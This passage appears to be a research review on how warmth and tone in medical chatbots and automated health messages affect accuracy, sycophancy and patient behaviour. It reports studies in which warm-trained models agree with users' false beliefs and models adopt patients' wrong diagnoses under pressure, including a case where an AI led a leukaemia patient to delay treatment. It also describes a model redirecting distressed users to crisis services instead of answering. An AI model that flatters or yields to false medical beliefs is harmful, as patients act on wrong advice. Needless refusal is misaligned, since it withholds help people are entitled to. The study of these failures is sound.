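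In another version, the user also suggested a wrong answer, to test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's belief even when that belief is wrong. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was already about seven points when users expressed no belief, so extra sycophancy probably accounts for only about four. When users expressed both an emotion and a false belief, the gap was 12.1 points.

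None of these averages accounts for the abstract's figure of error rates 10 to 30 points higher. That range seems to describe the worst combinations of model and message. The earlier version of the paper gives results for each model, averaged over the four question sets.

| Model | Extra errors, question alone | With sadness | With sadness and a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
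| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

In their press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describe warmer chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate", which readers could easily mistake for the usual effect. Only Qwen-32B came close to a 30-point gap. About a third of the combinations of model and message type reached 10 points, and most of those involved Qwen-32B or Mistral-Small. Messages expressing sadness widened the gap in three models and narrowed it in the other two, so even 11.9 points is not typical of every model.

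### Ruling out other explanations

Further training can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues gave the warm models standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the warm Llama-8B scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

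The warm models' shorter replies explained little of their higher error rate. Warm replies averaged 734 characters and original replies 877, and each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower. Adjusting for length reduced the average rise in error rate from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

Refusals may explain more of the rise on medical questions, at least in the two Llama models. The original versions declined about 5% of medical prompts and the warm versions fewer than 0.5%. The error rates exclude refusals. If the warm models mostly guessed wrong on questions that the originals had declined, this could account for up to about four points of the rise. A patient would still be worse off with a wrong guess than with advice to ask a doctor.

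The most important control was "cold" training, in which the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations but with direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

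Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the original models with only an instruction to write like a caring friend. The effects were smaller and less consistent. In the earlier version of the paper, these instructions made Llama-70B 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions, but 3.7 points less accurate when a sad user also stated a false belief. Qwen-32B became less accurate in both situations, by 4.1 and 10.3 points respectively.

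### The same conversations without a change of tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data, ShareGPT, may have made the answers worse. Its conversations often run over several turns, while the tests mostly consist of single questions that need precise answers. Training a model on one kind of text can make it worse at another, whatever the tone.

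To test this, they prepared 15,870 ShareGPT conversations in three versions: with ChatGPT's original replies, with uniformly warm replies, and with a tone matched to each question. They trained three models of about eight billion parameters on each version. The models trained on the original replies lost about as much accuracy as the warm models, or more, which suggests that warmth was not the main cause. On a mathematics test, for example, Llama lost 14 points and DeepSeek lost 27 after training on the original replies.

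The medical results below are percentages of correct answers. MedQA was multiple choice in this study, while Medical-o1 required written reasoning.

| Test and model | Before training | Original replies | Uniformly warm | Matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Llama | 59 | 57 | 56 | 61 |
| MedQA, Qwen3 | 66 | 63 | 62 | 61 |
| MedQA, DeepSeek | 68 | 58 | 59 | 58 |
| Medical-o1, Llama | 43 | 42 | 41 | 43 |
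| Medical-o1, Qwen3 | 49 | 37 | 35 | 39 |
| Medical-o1, DeepSeek | 47 | 37 | 37 | 36 |

On average, training on the original replies lowered scores by 5.0 points on MedQA and 7.7 on Medical-o1, while training on warm replies lowered them by 5.3 and 8.7. Warmth itself therefore lowered scores by a further point or less, which could easily be chance with 500 questions in one test and 700 in the other.

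### How far the cold control answers the objection

If the conversations themselves were harmful, the cold models should have become less accurate too, and on the whole they didn't. This is a good answer to Shi and colleagues, but an incomplete one, because cold replies aren't neutral. A direct style might improve accuracy and hide the damage from the data. The two results can be written as sums:

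rise in errors after warm training = d + w

rise in errors after cold training = d − c

Suppose warm training raises a model's error rate by 7.4 points and cold training leaves it unchanged. Warmth could be responsible for all 7.4 points if training on the conversations does no harm in itself and coldness has no benefit. But if the training adds 5 points whatever the tone, and coldness removes 5, warmth is responsible for only 2.4. This possibility is realistic, because Llama-70B became clearly more accurate after cold training.

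Other evidence suggests that the data did less damage in the original study than in the replication. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models kept their mathematical ability, while two of Shi and colleagues' three models lost much of theirs after training on the original replies. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate used for the open models in the original study, which may have made their models forget more.

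Their control also differs from the warm version in more than tone. The original replies came from ChatGPT in 2023 or earlier, so newer models may have learned worse answers by imitating an older model. In the first study, GPT-4o rewrote both the warm and the cold replies. Neither team tried the cleanest control, a neutral rewrite by the same model.

Shi and colleagues also did not test what happens when a patient states a false medical belief. Their sycophancy test concerned opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy. The models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time before training, so they had little room to get worse.

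Their experiment with instructions is harder to reconcile with their paper's title. It involved no training, so the training data can't explain the results. Telling Llama to write like a caring friend lowered its score from 55.0% to 42.6% on MedQA and from 43.4% to 21.7% on Medical-o1. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, scored 2.4 points lower on MedQA and 2.4 points higher on Medical-o1. But the same instructions raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, so they must have changed more than its tone.

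The 8.6-point rise is therefore probably too high an estimate of how much warmth alone worsens answers to ordinary medical questions. The evidence is better that warmth makes some models more likely to go along with a user's mistake. Warm models did even worse by comparison when users stated false beliefs, and instructing models to be warm, without training them to be, sometimes had a similar effect.

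### Tone matched to the task

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues propose varying the tone with the task. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples, with a direct tone for mathematics, logic and law, a firm tone for correcting false claims, a professional tone for medicine and safety, and a warm tone for emotional support. For comparison, they trained the same models on uniformly warm answers to the same questions.

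The uniformly warm and matched-tone versions both did much less damage than the ShareGPT conversations. The clearest remaining loss under uniform warmth was on a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, where honesty scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen3 and 13 for DeepSeek. With matched tone, Llama lost 8 points and DeepSeek 6, while Qwen3 gained 20. Matched tone also made Llama less sycophantic, though Llama still sided with the user about 90% of the time.

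Medical accuracy didn't benefit in the same way. The uniformly warm models beat the matched ones by 2 to 4 points on MedQA, and neither group was consistently better on Medical-o1. The training set also included practice questions from the same sources as both medical tests, which may have offset some of the lost accuracy. This experiment had no version without a tone change, so it can't show whether the smaller losses came from more suitable data, the practice questions or a smaller training set.

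Emotional messages also caused problems for a model without warmth training. When Shi and colleagues added sentences expressing feelings such as sadness or desperation to 100 Medical-o1 questions, the score of Llama without warmth training fell from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. The uniformly warm version's score fell only from 53% to 49%, which suggests that warmth training doesn't always make a model more vulnerable to a patient's distress.

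Instructions can also match a model's tone to the task without training. One set of instructions told the models to put accuracy first and never agree with a wrong claim out of warmth. It raised Llama's score by 3.6 points on MedQA and 3.3 on Medical-o1. Another set, which asked for warmth only on emotional subjects, also improved Llama's medical scores but made GPT-4o-mini less empathic than a plain instruction did, even in counselling.

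A different solution is to settle the medical content before adjusting the tone. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), researchers had AI edit physicians' replies to make them more empathic. The edited replies kept the facts, while replies that AI wrote from scratch were empathic but included invented medical details. For the patient with normal blood pressure, a clinician would write "Keep taking the tablets" and the model would add only the sympathy.

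### Medical sycophancy in newer models

The warmth-training experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues used models from 2024, and those by Shi and colleagues used small models from 2024 and 2025. Neither team trained a 2026 model, so the effect on assistants now in use could be smaller or larger. Recent studies have tested newer models for medical sycophancy but did not change their tone.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) opens with the case of an elderly man with leukaemia. An AI had wrongly convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make him worse. By the time he agreed to treatment, it was too late. The researchers gave nine models 1,391 medical cases. A simulated patient then insisted on a diagnosis in three further messages, without reporting new symptoms.

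The nine models adopted a patient's wrong diagnosis as the most likely one in 23.2% of conversations on average, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then the free models in the two most widely used chat assistants, did better than average, adopting the plausible wrong diagnosis in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations. They also rarely or never accepted an invented disease, while Gemma-3-27B, an older model, did so half the time.

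Even so, both newer models lost about 12 points of accuracy on exam cases after the patient insisted on a plausible wrong diagnosis. They often dropped a correct diagnosis without adopting the patient's, choosing a third that nobody had suggested. Across the nine models, the leading diagnosis changed in 65% of conversations when the patient expressed doubt without naming a disease.

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates with factual health questions and a single challenge. The five models tested gave in to a false claim 7.0% of the time when the user raised it after a correct answer, and 2.5% when it was in the first message. They also gave in more often when the user claimed to be a physician. Including the verified answer in the models' instructions helped, but they still gave in 6.3% of the time after a challenge.

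*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) links tone to sycophancy more directly, through a test in which 13 models played characters who were more or less agreeable. In nine of them, more agreeable characters validated the user's opinions more often. But most models were less sycophantic when playing a character than when playing none, so giving an assistant a personality need not make it more sycophantic. An agreeable personality is riskier than a less agreeable one for a patient who wants to hear that they can stop taking their tablets.

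## Automated messages and assistants in real use

None of the chatbot experiments checked whether patients took a tablet or kept an appointment. Health systems and pharmacies have records of who had a vaccine, collected a prescription or attended an appointment, and they have sent automated texts to far more people than a laboratory could recruit. Most of those texts came from fixed scripts, so they are better evidence about the wording of a single message than about conversations with a language model.

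### Nineteen ways to offer a flu vaccine

The largest trials of wording are megastudies, which test many messages at once on one population and measure one outcome. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* credits the idea to Milkman and colleagues, who ran two on flu vaccination. For one, in autumn 2020, small teams of behavioural scientists wrote 19 sets of text messages. The researchers randomly assigned 47,306 patients with upcoming appointments at two health systems in the north-eastern United States to receive either one of these sets or only the usual appointment reminder.

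Of the patients who got only the usual reminder, 42% had a flu vaccine at the appointment or in the three days before it. The texts raised that figure by 2.1 percentage points on average. The most successful set told patients in plain language that a vaccine was available, and later that one "has been reserved for your appointment". It raised the figure by an estimated 4.6 points, or 2.8 after correcting for the luck that usually inflates the best of 19 results.

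The researchers then used online workers' ratings of qualities such as casualness to look for features that the better messages shared. Messages did better when they resembled what patients expect from a healthcare provider, meaning they were not surprising, casual or interactive. One of the least effective was a picture of a dog telling a cat a joke about spreading the flu. Expectancy violation theory predicts this result. Few other studies of informality have recorded what patients did.

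The result is shaky, though. The 19 effects differed by no more than chance could explain (p = 0.27), so the ranking of the messages may be mostly noise. Although tens of thousands of patients took part, the analysis of features compares only 19 messages. The researchers did this analysis after the trial and merged surprise, casualness and interactivity into one score. Every set of texts, including the joke, had a positive estimated effect. At worst, the joke seems to have helped less than another message would have, and there is no sign that it put patients off the vaccine.

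The other megastudy tested 22 texts with 689,693 Walmart pharmacy customers. According to *A guide to megastudies*, all 22 did better than no message. The most effective approaches were telling people that a flu shot was "waiting" for them and reminding them more than once. This supports the "reserved" wording, as does the success of "claim your dose" in the Californian COVID-19 trial, but it provides little evidence on whether casual wording does harm.

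The finding on casual messages is consistent with what people say they expect from medical advice. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, a survey of people caring for children, some respondents wanted less warmth when a question was urgent or factual. One did not want an AI "sounding more like a friend at a kitchen table". Another said familiar wording was so unlike a medical professional that they doubted the information, and 18 rejected any show of empathy from AI. But respondents were judging advice about a child's infection, where a chatty tone is much more jarring than in a routine flu reminder.

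Interactive messages may still help when patients have questions. *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention* (Lan, Zhu and Cheng, 2026) cites a randomised field trial in Argentina in which a two-way chatbot led to more COVID-19 vaccinations than a one-way reminder. People unsure about a new vaccine may have more to discuss than patients who want a flu vaccine and already have an appointment. The chatbot could also supply information that the reminder left out, so its manner may not explain its advantage.

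The choice of outcome can make new wording look more successful than it is. *Effects of Behavioral Economics–Based Messaging on Appointment Scheduling Through Patient Portals* compared ordinary reminders about cervical screening with ones that used behavioural nudges. A patient portal is the secure website where patients book visits and message their clinic. Patients who received the nudges had 62% higher odds of scheduling a Pap smear but only 7% higher odds of completing the appointment. Some may have booked online instead of ringing the clinic. The study did not randomise patients, so even the smaller figure may partly reflect differences between the groups.

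### Six trials of chatbots for medication adherence

*Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest summary of how chatbots affect adherence to long-term medicines. It pooled six randomised trials and found a standardised mean difference of 0.69 in favour of chatbots (95% interval 0.17 to 1.22). If adherence follows a bell curve, the average patient with a chatbot did better than about 75% of patients without one. Results varied greatly between trials, and chance explains almost none of the variation (I² was 97%).

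| Patients | Number | What the chatbot group received | Measure | Chatbot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, United States | 28 | An app that confirmed visually that patients took each dose and alerted staff to missed ones | Pill count | 97.2% | 90.6% |
| Statin users, United States | 182 | Personalised prompts every week to every month | Days covered by refills | 74.2% | 63.9% |
| Cancer, India | 262 | Reminders and education | Questionnaire score | 4.95 | 3.59 |
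| High blood pressure, Pakistan | 439 | Daily WhatsApp reminders, education and a doctor on call at all hours | Adherent by pill count | 83 of 220 | 2 of 219 |
| Type 2 diabetes, Spain | 85 | Weekly coaching and answers to questions | Adherent by questionnaire | 72.4% | 52% |
| Heart and related conditions, United States | 4,640 | Texts after a late refill | Days covered by refills | 63.0% | 60.6% |

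In all six trials, the control group received standard care with no chatbot. None compared two tones, so the pooled effect can't show whether a kind chatbot works better than a curt one. The reminders, the education or the doctor on call could account for the benefit. In the stroke trial, patients knew that software was monitoring whether they took their tablets and would report them if they didn't, so the app might have worked just as well with a less friendly tone.

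The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measured adherence. Chen and colleagues found an SMD of 1.14 for self-reports, 1.05 for pill counts and 0.13 for refill records, and the interval for refills included zero. Patients who like a chatbot may exaggerate how well they follow its advice. But the refill figure comes from two trials that used neither of the other measures, and their chatbots may have been less useful.

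There are reasons to doubt some of the large results. In the Pakistani trial, under 1% of the control group counted as adherent, while Chen and colleagues give 27–40% as the usual range for high blood pressure. Either the trial used an unusually strict definition or the control group was unusual. The questionnaire that the reviewers count as self-reported adherence in that trial measures self-efficacy, which is patients' confidence that they can take their medicines properly. The Indian trial relied on self-report from patients who knew which group they were in, yet the reviewers rated its risk of bias as low, as they did for the other five trials.

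The average also weights small trials far above their share of the patients. The largest trial had 82% of all the patients and an SMD of 0.05. Weighting the trials by number of patients would give an average of roughly 0.2. Neither figure reliably predicts the effect of any particular assistant, because the trials tested such different packages of support. Chen and colleagues add that most of the chatbots seemed to follow predefined rules and could not handle unexpected questions without human help, unlike current language models.

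### Plain reminders, nudges and a chatbot in Colorado

The trial with 4,640 patients in the chatbot comparison had two other groups, so it is more informative about wording than is apparent from the meta-analysis. In *Personalized Patient Data and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Adherence* (2025), Ho, Glorioso and colleagues randomised 9,501 adults at three health systems in Colorado. All were at least seven days late refilling a prescription for a condition such as high blood pressure, diabetes or heart disease. Three groups received up to five messages over ten days each time they were late, and the fourth received usual care.

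The generic reminder was plain; PCMed Project's *RCT Results* gives the example "You are due to refill your [drug name]". The behavioural nudge began "Hi [name]. We noticed you haven't refilled your [drug name]" and invited a numbered reply. The third group received nudges and a chatbot that asked about common obstacles to taking medicines. The trial's protocol, *The NUDGE trial pragmatic trial to enhance cardiovascular medication adherence*, called the chatbot an "artificial intelligent interactive chat bot", but the final report describes it as a fixed-message one that followed preprogrammed algorithms.

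The main outcome was the share of days covered by refills over a year. The table shows differences from usual care in percentage points, adjusted for patients' characteristics.

| Group | Days covered over 12 months | Difference at 12 months (95% interval) | Difference at 3 months | Median length of first gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic reminder | 62.0% | 2.2 (0.3 to 4.2) | 5.6 | 9 days |
| Nudge | 62.3% | 2.0 (0.1 to 3.9) | 4.8 | 9 days |
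| Nudge and chatbot | 63.0% | 2.3 (0.4 to 4.2) | 5.2 | 10 days |
| Usual care | 60.6% | | | 15 days |

After correcting for multiple comparisons, Ho and colleagues concluded that the messages had not improved adherence, even though none of the intervals at 12 months includes zero. Making three comparisons at the usual 5% threshold gives up to about a one-in-seven chance of at least one false positive, so they divided the threshold by three, to 1.7%. The p-values for the generic, nudge and chatbot groups were 2%, 4% and 2%, so all three were above the new threshold, two of them only slightly.

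The correction is a good safeguard against singling out one of three messages that did well by chance. But all three gave almost the same result, so any text about a late refill plausibly has a small benefit. A gain of 2.3 percentage points is about eight more days a year with medicine in hand. The texts made no detectable difference to emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths.

The comparison between the generic reminder and the nudge is closer to a test of tone than anything in the other five trials. The researchers had planned to compare the message groups formally only if at least one beat usual care, and none did. But the adjusted effects of the two messages were only 0.2 points apart, and with groups of this size, the margin of error for a difference is about two points either way. The greeting, the patient's name and the invitation to reply are therefore unlikely to have changed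 refills by more than about two points. Adding the chatbot also made little difference.

This doesn't rule out a larger effect from worse wording, since neither message was insulting. The friendly nudge may also have felt intrusive, because "We noticed you haven't" could remind a patient that someone is watching. Refill records could also miss changes in whether patients took their tablets each day.

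The messages seem to have worked mainly by bringing forward the next refill. At three months, coverage was about five percentage points higher in patients who received texts than in the usual care group, or four to five days of medicine. Their first gap was also about five days shorter. Ho and colleagues made the three-month comparison after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence, but the two figures match. A reminder can prompt someone who forgot, but it can't change the medicine's cost or side effects.

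In TEXTMEDS, an Australian trial described in *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management*, personalised texts also had no effect on adherence or cholesterol at 12 months. The trial included 1,424 patients who had recently had a heart attack or similar emergency.

### Asa, a WhatsApp assistant for cervical screening

Trials that measure how many patients acted rarely record what those patients thought of the wording. Asa is a generative AI receptionist that invites patients of a London GP surgery to cervical screening and books their appointments over WhatsApp. For *Patient perceptions of rapport in a health appointment booking chatbot*, Dippold, Ghosh and Mold (2026) interviewed seven patients at the surgery and surveyed 300 people eligible for screening. They analysed the answers for signs of rapport, meaning how well people felt the assistant managed its relationship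 with them.

According to the University of Surrey's *Pushy NHS chatbots risk putting patients off screening appointments, researchers warn* (2026), some people responded well to Asa. They called it "friendly", "kind" and "not forceful", and liked that it fitted into their existing routines. Several found it easier to tell an assistant with a female persona that they had to cancel because of their period than to tell a male receptionist.

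Although a woman's name may make an embarrassing subject easier to raise, other human-like features backfired. Asa told patients they could "chat to me as if I am a real person", which drew attention to the pretence, and many found it suspicious. Worries about impersonation, data security and the blurred line between person and machine were the most consistently negative finding. Dippold and colleagues conclude that human-like features can strengthen or weaken every aspect of rapport they studied.

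Many people also found follow-up messages within 24 hours intrusive. The pressure to answer quickly felt unfair to people with mental health problems, neurodivergent conditions or demanding caring duties. The complaint is more about timing than wording, since even a polite message can seem impatient if it is the second in a day. The pharmacy megastudy found that repeated reminders helped, so designers have to weigh the extra appointments against the irritation. Longer intervals between messages might keep some of the benefit.

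The complaint about "Let's book you in" is the most useful one for comparing theories. In politeness theory, "let's" is a softener, but patients described the phrase as aggressive. Reactance theory predicts this better, since the phrase assumes a decision that the patient hasn't made. Yet the vaccine announcements that worked in North Carolina also assumed agreement, and a text saying that a flu shot is reserved does too, though more gently.

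Patients might therefore object to a phrase that increases attendance. Presumptive wording might also work for a vaccine but fail for an intimate examination, especially when it comes from software on the patient's own phone. Dippold and colleagues studied perceptions, so we can't use their results to decide between these possibilities. The press release's warning that pushy chatbots may put patients off screening is a reasonable hypothesis. To test it, the surgery would have to randomise which patients receive the phrase and count completed screenings.

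All 300 survey respondents were eligible for screening, but they were not necessarily users of Asa. Only the seven interviewees came from the surgery where it was on trial. People may react differently to a sample dialogue than to an unexpected WhatsApp message during a working day.

### Portal drafts and consumer chatbots

Many patients receive AI-drafted messages that a clinician has edited. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages. Several found the drafts more empathic than clinicians' own replies. In live pilots, however, clinicians used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and did not consistently save time. The drafts also tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies.

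*A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout* describes a pilot in which clinicians used 20% of the drafts over five weeks and commonly criticized them as wordy and "robotic" in tone. In the blinded comparisons, by contrast, readers usually found chatbots more empathic. One explanation is that the clinicians were reading the drafts as messages in their own name to patients they knew, and a sympathetic paragraph that impresses a stranger can sound wrong from a doctor who normally writes two lines.

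The pilots provide little evidence of how patients respond to the tone of the drafts, because patients received the edited versions. Researchers commonly measured how much of a draft clinicians changed and how long the draft was. Neither measure shows whether a clinician deleted false warmth or corrected a dose.

Patients may dislike AI-written supportive messages even when a clinician has reviewed them. Caring Contacts are brief supportive messages for people at risk of suicide. *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts* reports that most of the young people interviewed disliked the idea of AI generating these messages, even with review by their care team, mainly because it seemed impersonal. One compared it with finding out that a teacher had used AI to write their school recommendation, which "hurt a little bit". The question was hypothetical, but their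 answers suggest that false warmth matters most when a message is meant to show care, which few people expect of a refill reminder.

*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) found a different fault in chatbots that people consult directly. In the medical conversations it rated, the language models were mostly polite and factual but responded little to emotional cues. They would say they were "sorry to hear" about the first complaint, then give alarming possible diagnoses without similar acknowledgement. In one conversation, the model went from calling symptoms "likely to be short-lived" to calling them "a cause for concern" without explaining the change. Such replies are blunt despite their courteous wording, and a rating of the opening reply alone would miss this.

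Products also differ in empathy. *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs* found ChatGPT more empathic than Gemini and Copilot in answering young people's questions about life after melanoma. But some patients may not want more empathy. In *Walk-in Patient's Perspectives on Intake Chatbots* (2024), 33 clinic patients used either a language model or a chat that medical professionals secretly operated. They received both equally well, but the amount of empathy affected how sincere the chatbot seemed.

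There is less evidence on whether people follow what consumer chatbots tell them. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online workers, of whom 63 had used a chatbot based on a language model for health information. Thirty of the 63 (48%) had followed its advice and 12 had cross-checked it. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media, although people rated all these sources as similarly trustworthy. With only 63 users, the true share who follow chatbot advice could be from about 36% to 60%.

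The survey recorded what people remembered doing, and some of the advice may have been as easy to follow as drinking more water. It didn't cover how the advice was worded, so it can't show whether tone affected whether people followed it. Lan and colleagues came closer to answering that question by surveying 416 Americans who had talked to Florence, the World Health Organization's chatbot. People who found Florence caring and understanding also tended to see the organisation as more willing to listen, and those who saw it that way had stronger intentions to be vaccinated. But they gave all these answers in one session, and 84% had already had a COVID-19 vaccine, so a general liking for the organisation or for vaccines could explain the whole pattern.

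Larger studies of consumer assistants have had aims other than studying tone. *SymptomAI* (2026) collected 13,917 conversations in which people described their own symptoms, and compared the assistant's suggested diagnoses with those that participants later reported from clinicians. Such a dataset is useful for judging accuracy, but to study tone, researchers would also need to vary the wording and find out who sought care, who waited and who gave up halfway through.

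### Patients who leave without explaining

An assistant's average satisfaction score can rise because unhappy patients have stopped using it. Suppose 70 of 100 patients rate an assistant 5 out of 5 and the other 30, who find it patronising, rate it 2, for an average of 4.1. If those 30 mute the assistant and the others still rate it 5, the average in the next survey will be 5, even though the wording hasn't changed and 30 patients no longer see their reminders.

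Usage logs can record that a patient didn't reply to a message, but not why. In the Colorado trial, 38% of patients replied, most often to ask about the study or to ask for the pharmacy's refill line. The other 62% include people who read the text and went straight to the pharmacy, people who ignored it and people who never saw it. Replies can also be ambiguous. Patients could stop a series of reminders by answering "DONE", which an annoyed patient might do without refilling anything.

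The problem is worse when the log is also the measure of adherence. Chen and colleagues describe a study of 40 cancer patients, outside their pooled analysis, in which a chatbot recorded a dose when the patient replied "TAKEN". Adherence by this measure was 71.8%. A patient who took every tablet but got tired of replying would look non-adherent, while one who missed doses but replied "TAKEN" out of politeness would look more adherent than they were. A change of tone could therefore change the recorded adherence even if patients took the same doses.

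People who reply to messages also differ from those who don't. Shore-Plavec, Zucker and colleagues (2025) returned to the Colorado trial to study engagement, and the title of their paper, *Engagement With Text Messaging Improves Cardiovascular Medication Adherence*, presents it as a cause of better adherence. But nobody randomised patients to reply, and organised patients may both answer texts and refill prescriptions on time. *Interaction with SMS text-reminders correlate with improved medication adherence and readmission rates*, a study of people with heart failure, found a similar link, with the caveat that it might reflect which patients chose to engage. If so, making messages chattier to get more replies wouldn't necessarily lead to more refills.

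Complaints and interviews supply reasons that logs lack, but only from people willing to give them. The University of Surrey team planned to interview users of the screening assistant as well as people who were hesitant about it or had not yet tried it. This is a sensible way to widen the range of views, but someone who blocked Asa after the second message in a day may also decline an hour-long interview. Patients who are ill, busy or less confident in English may stop responding rather than write a complaint.

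Even trials can miss the patients most likely to object to automated messages. Before the Colorado trial began, 1,396 of the 13,444 patients who received a letter about it returned a form to opt out. Some of them may have disliked automated messages, but the trial couldn't measure their reactions. For those who stayed, pharmacy records were useful because they covered patients who never replied. But some records didn't include medicines bought elsewhere with a discount card, so a patient who gave up treatment after an irritating text could look the same as one who had found a cheaper pharmacy.

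## How to evaluate the tone of a deployed assistant

A clinic can't rely on complaints to find out that its assistant is patronising, because unhappy patients may leave without complaining. It has to look for poor wording itself, ideally before patients see it. Test conversations can show how an assistant writes, but only a trial with real patients can show whether the wording changes what patients do.

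### Criteria that different readers apply alike

The simplest approach is to ask people how condescending a reply is, but they often disagree. For *Don't Patronize Me!* (2020), two annotators looked for patronising language about vulnerable groups. Their kappa (κ), a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.41. Excluding paragraphs that either annotator found borderline raised it to 0.61. *TalkDown* (2019), a collection of condescending comments with their context, reports a κ of 0.61 on a five-point scale and 0.73 after merging the points into three.

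Clinicians can disagree even more. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, clinicians rated the empathy and professionalism of a model's answers, and their intraclass correlation (ICC), a similar measure of agreement for numerical ratings, was −0.18. Most ratings were favourable, which left little variation to agree on, but a clinic still couldn't use such scores to tell good replies from bad ones.

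Naming the wording to look for should help. *GrandGuard* (2026), a set of safety tests for chatbots used by older people, prohibits addressing them "as if they were toddlers or pets". That rule covers "cute little old thing" but could easily miss "Let's take our tablet". The Iowa elderspeak features are more specific, and most apply to text. The criteria below adapt them and also cover the other three failures.

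| Failure | Mark a reply that does any of these | Leave these unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Condescension | Uses a pet name or nursery word; says "we" for something only the patient does; praises an ordinary act; adds a question that expects a yes; makes a procedure sound trivial | Short sentences, explained terms, a plain instruction, a check that the patient has understood |
| Bluntness | Blames the patient; gives bad news with no acknowledgement or next step; ignores a fear the patient has expressed; sends the patient elsewhere without answering | A clear finding or recommendation |
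| Informality | Uses slang, a joke or an emoji about something serious; uses a first name without the patient's agreement | Contractions and everyday words |
| False warmth | Claims a feeling or experience that software can't have; promises help the clinic doesn't offer; gives sympathy but leaves out a needed correction or warning | A restatement of the problem, or a brief acknowledgement followed by the advice |

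Short phrases and directives count as elderspeak in the Iowa scheme but not here, because they are hard to avoid in clear instructions. Graders should quote the words they mark so someone else can check the decision.

Unanswered questions count as bluntness because the two raters in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* disagreed about how to score them. The raters agreed least about hostility. When a model failed to respond, one saw a technical fault and the other saw hostile behaviour. They decided to mark a model down if it ignored an obvious question or kept referring the user elsewhere. This seems the right choice, because a worried patient can't tell whether an empty reply is a fault or a snub.

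Grading criteria usually need several rounds of revision. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026) had clinicians at the Mayo Clinic grade small batches of replies to prostate cancer patients, discuss their disagreements and rewrite the criteria. Between the first two rounds, agreement on correctness rose from an intraclass correlation of 0.50 to 0.69, although the second batch had only 15 pairs of replies. The clinicians also dropped "trustworthiness" because they found it hard to judge from a patient's point of view. A clinic could instead keep such a criterion and ask patients to grade replies on it.

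### Test conversations

A useful test changes one thing about the patient and keeps the medical facts the same. For example, the clinic can send the assistant the same message twice from a patient with normal blood pressure who wants to stop their tablets, with an age of 34 in the record the first time and 84 the second. If pet names or praise appear only in replies to the older patient, the assistant is responding to a stereotype. Replies vary from run to run, so the clinic needs to send each version many times.

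*Emotional and Literacy Adaptation in Large Language Model–Based Medical Guidance* (Casino, Martínez-Ballesté and Batista, 2026) provides emotional and literacy levels that evaluators can reuse. The five emotional levels run from an irritable patient who wants blunt facts to a very anxious one who needs reassurance, and the three literacy levels run from simple step-by-step explanations to technical language. The four models tested adapted well to literacy but less consistently to emotion.

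But Casino and colleagues told the models which levels to write for, and used just one patient and one question. A deployed assistant has to infer the levels from what the patient writes, so test messages should show fear or limited literacy without stating it. A frightened patient might write "is this the thing my dad died of".

Two ages, three literacy levels, two languages, three emotions, good or bad news, and a correct or mistaken belief make 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 versions of a single question. Software can easily run all of them, but that is more than clinicians can read. It makes sense to vary one feature at a time and then add the riskiest combinations, such as a frightened patient with limited literacy who believes the tablets are harmful.

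The tests also need several turns, because an assistant that answers the first message well may repeat the same expression of sympathy five times or give way when the patient insists. A script could have the patient start with a routine question, then reveal a fear, then state a mistaken belief and defend it. Testers can't write all of the patient's messages in advance, because the patient has to respond to what the assistant says.

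One way to evaluate tone is to have another model play the patient. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi et al., 2026), an Amazon benchmark, tested ten models on 1,200 simulated scenarios of up to 15 turns. The simulated patients were cooperative, anxious, terse, stoic, sceptical or confused. Their personality affected the scores more than their age, gender or the severity of their condition did. With anxious patients, two of the weaker models fell back on formulaic reassurance and got their worst conversation scores. Some of the weakest models also dropped a correct recommendation to seek urgent care when the patient objected.

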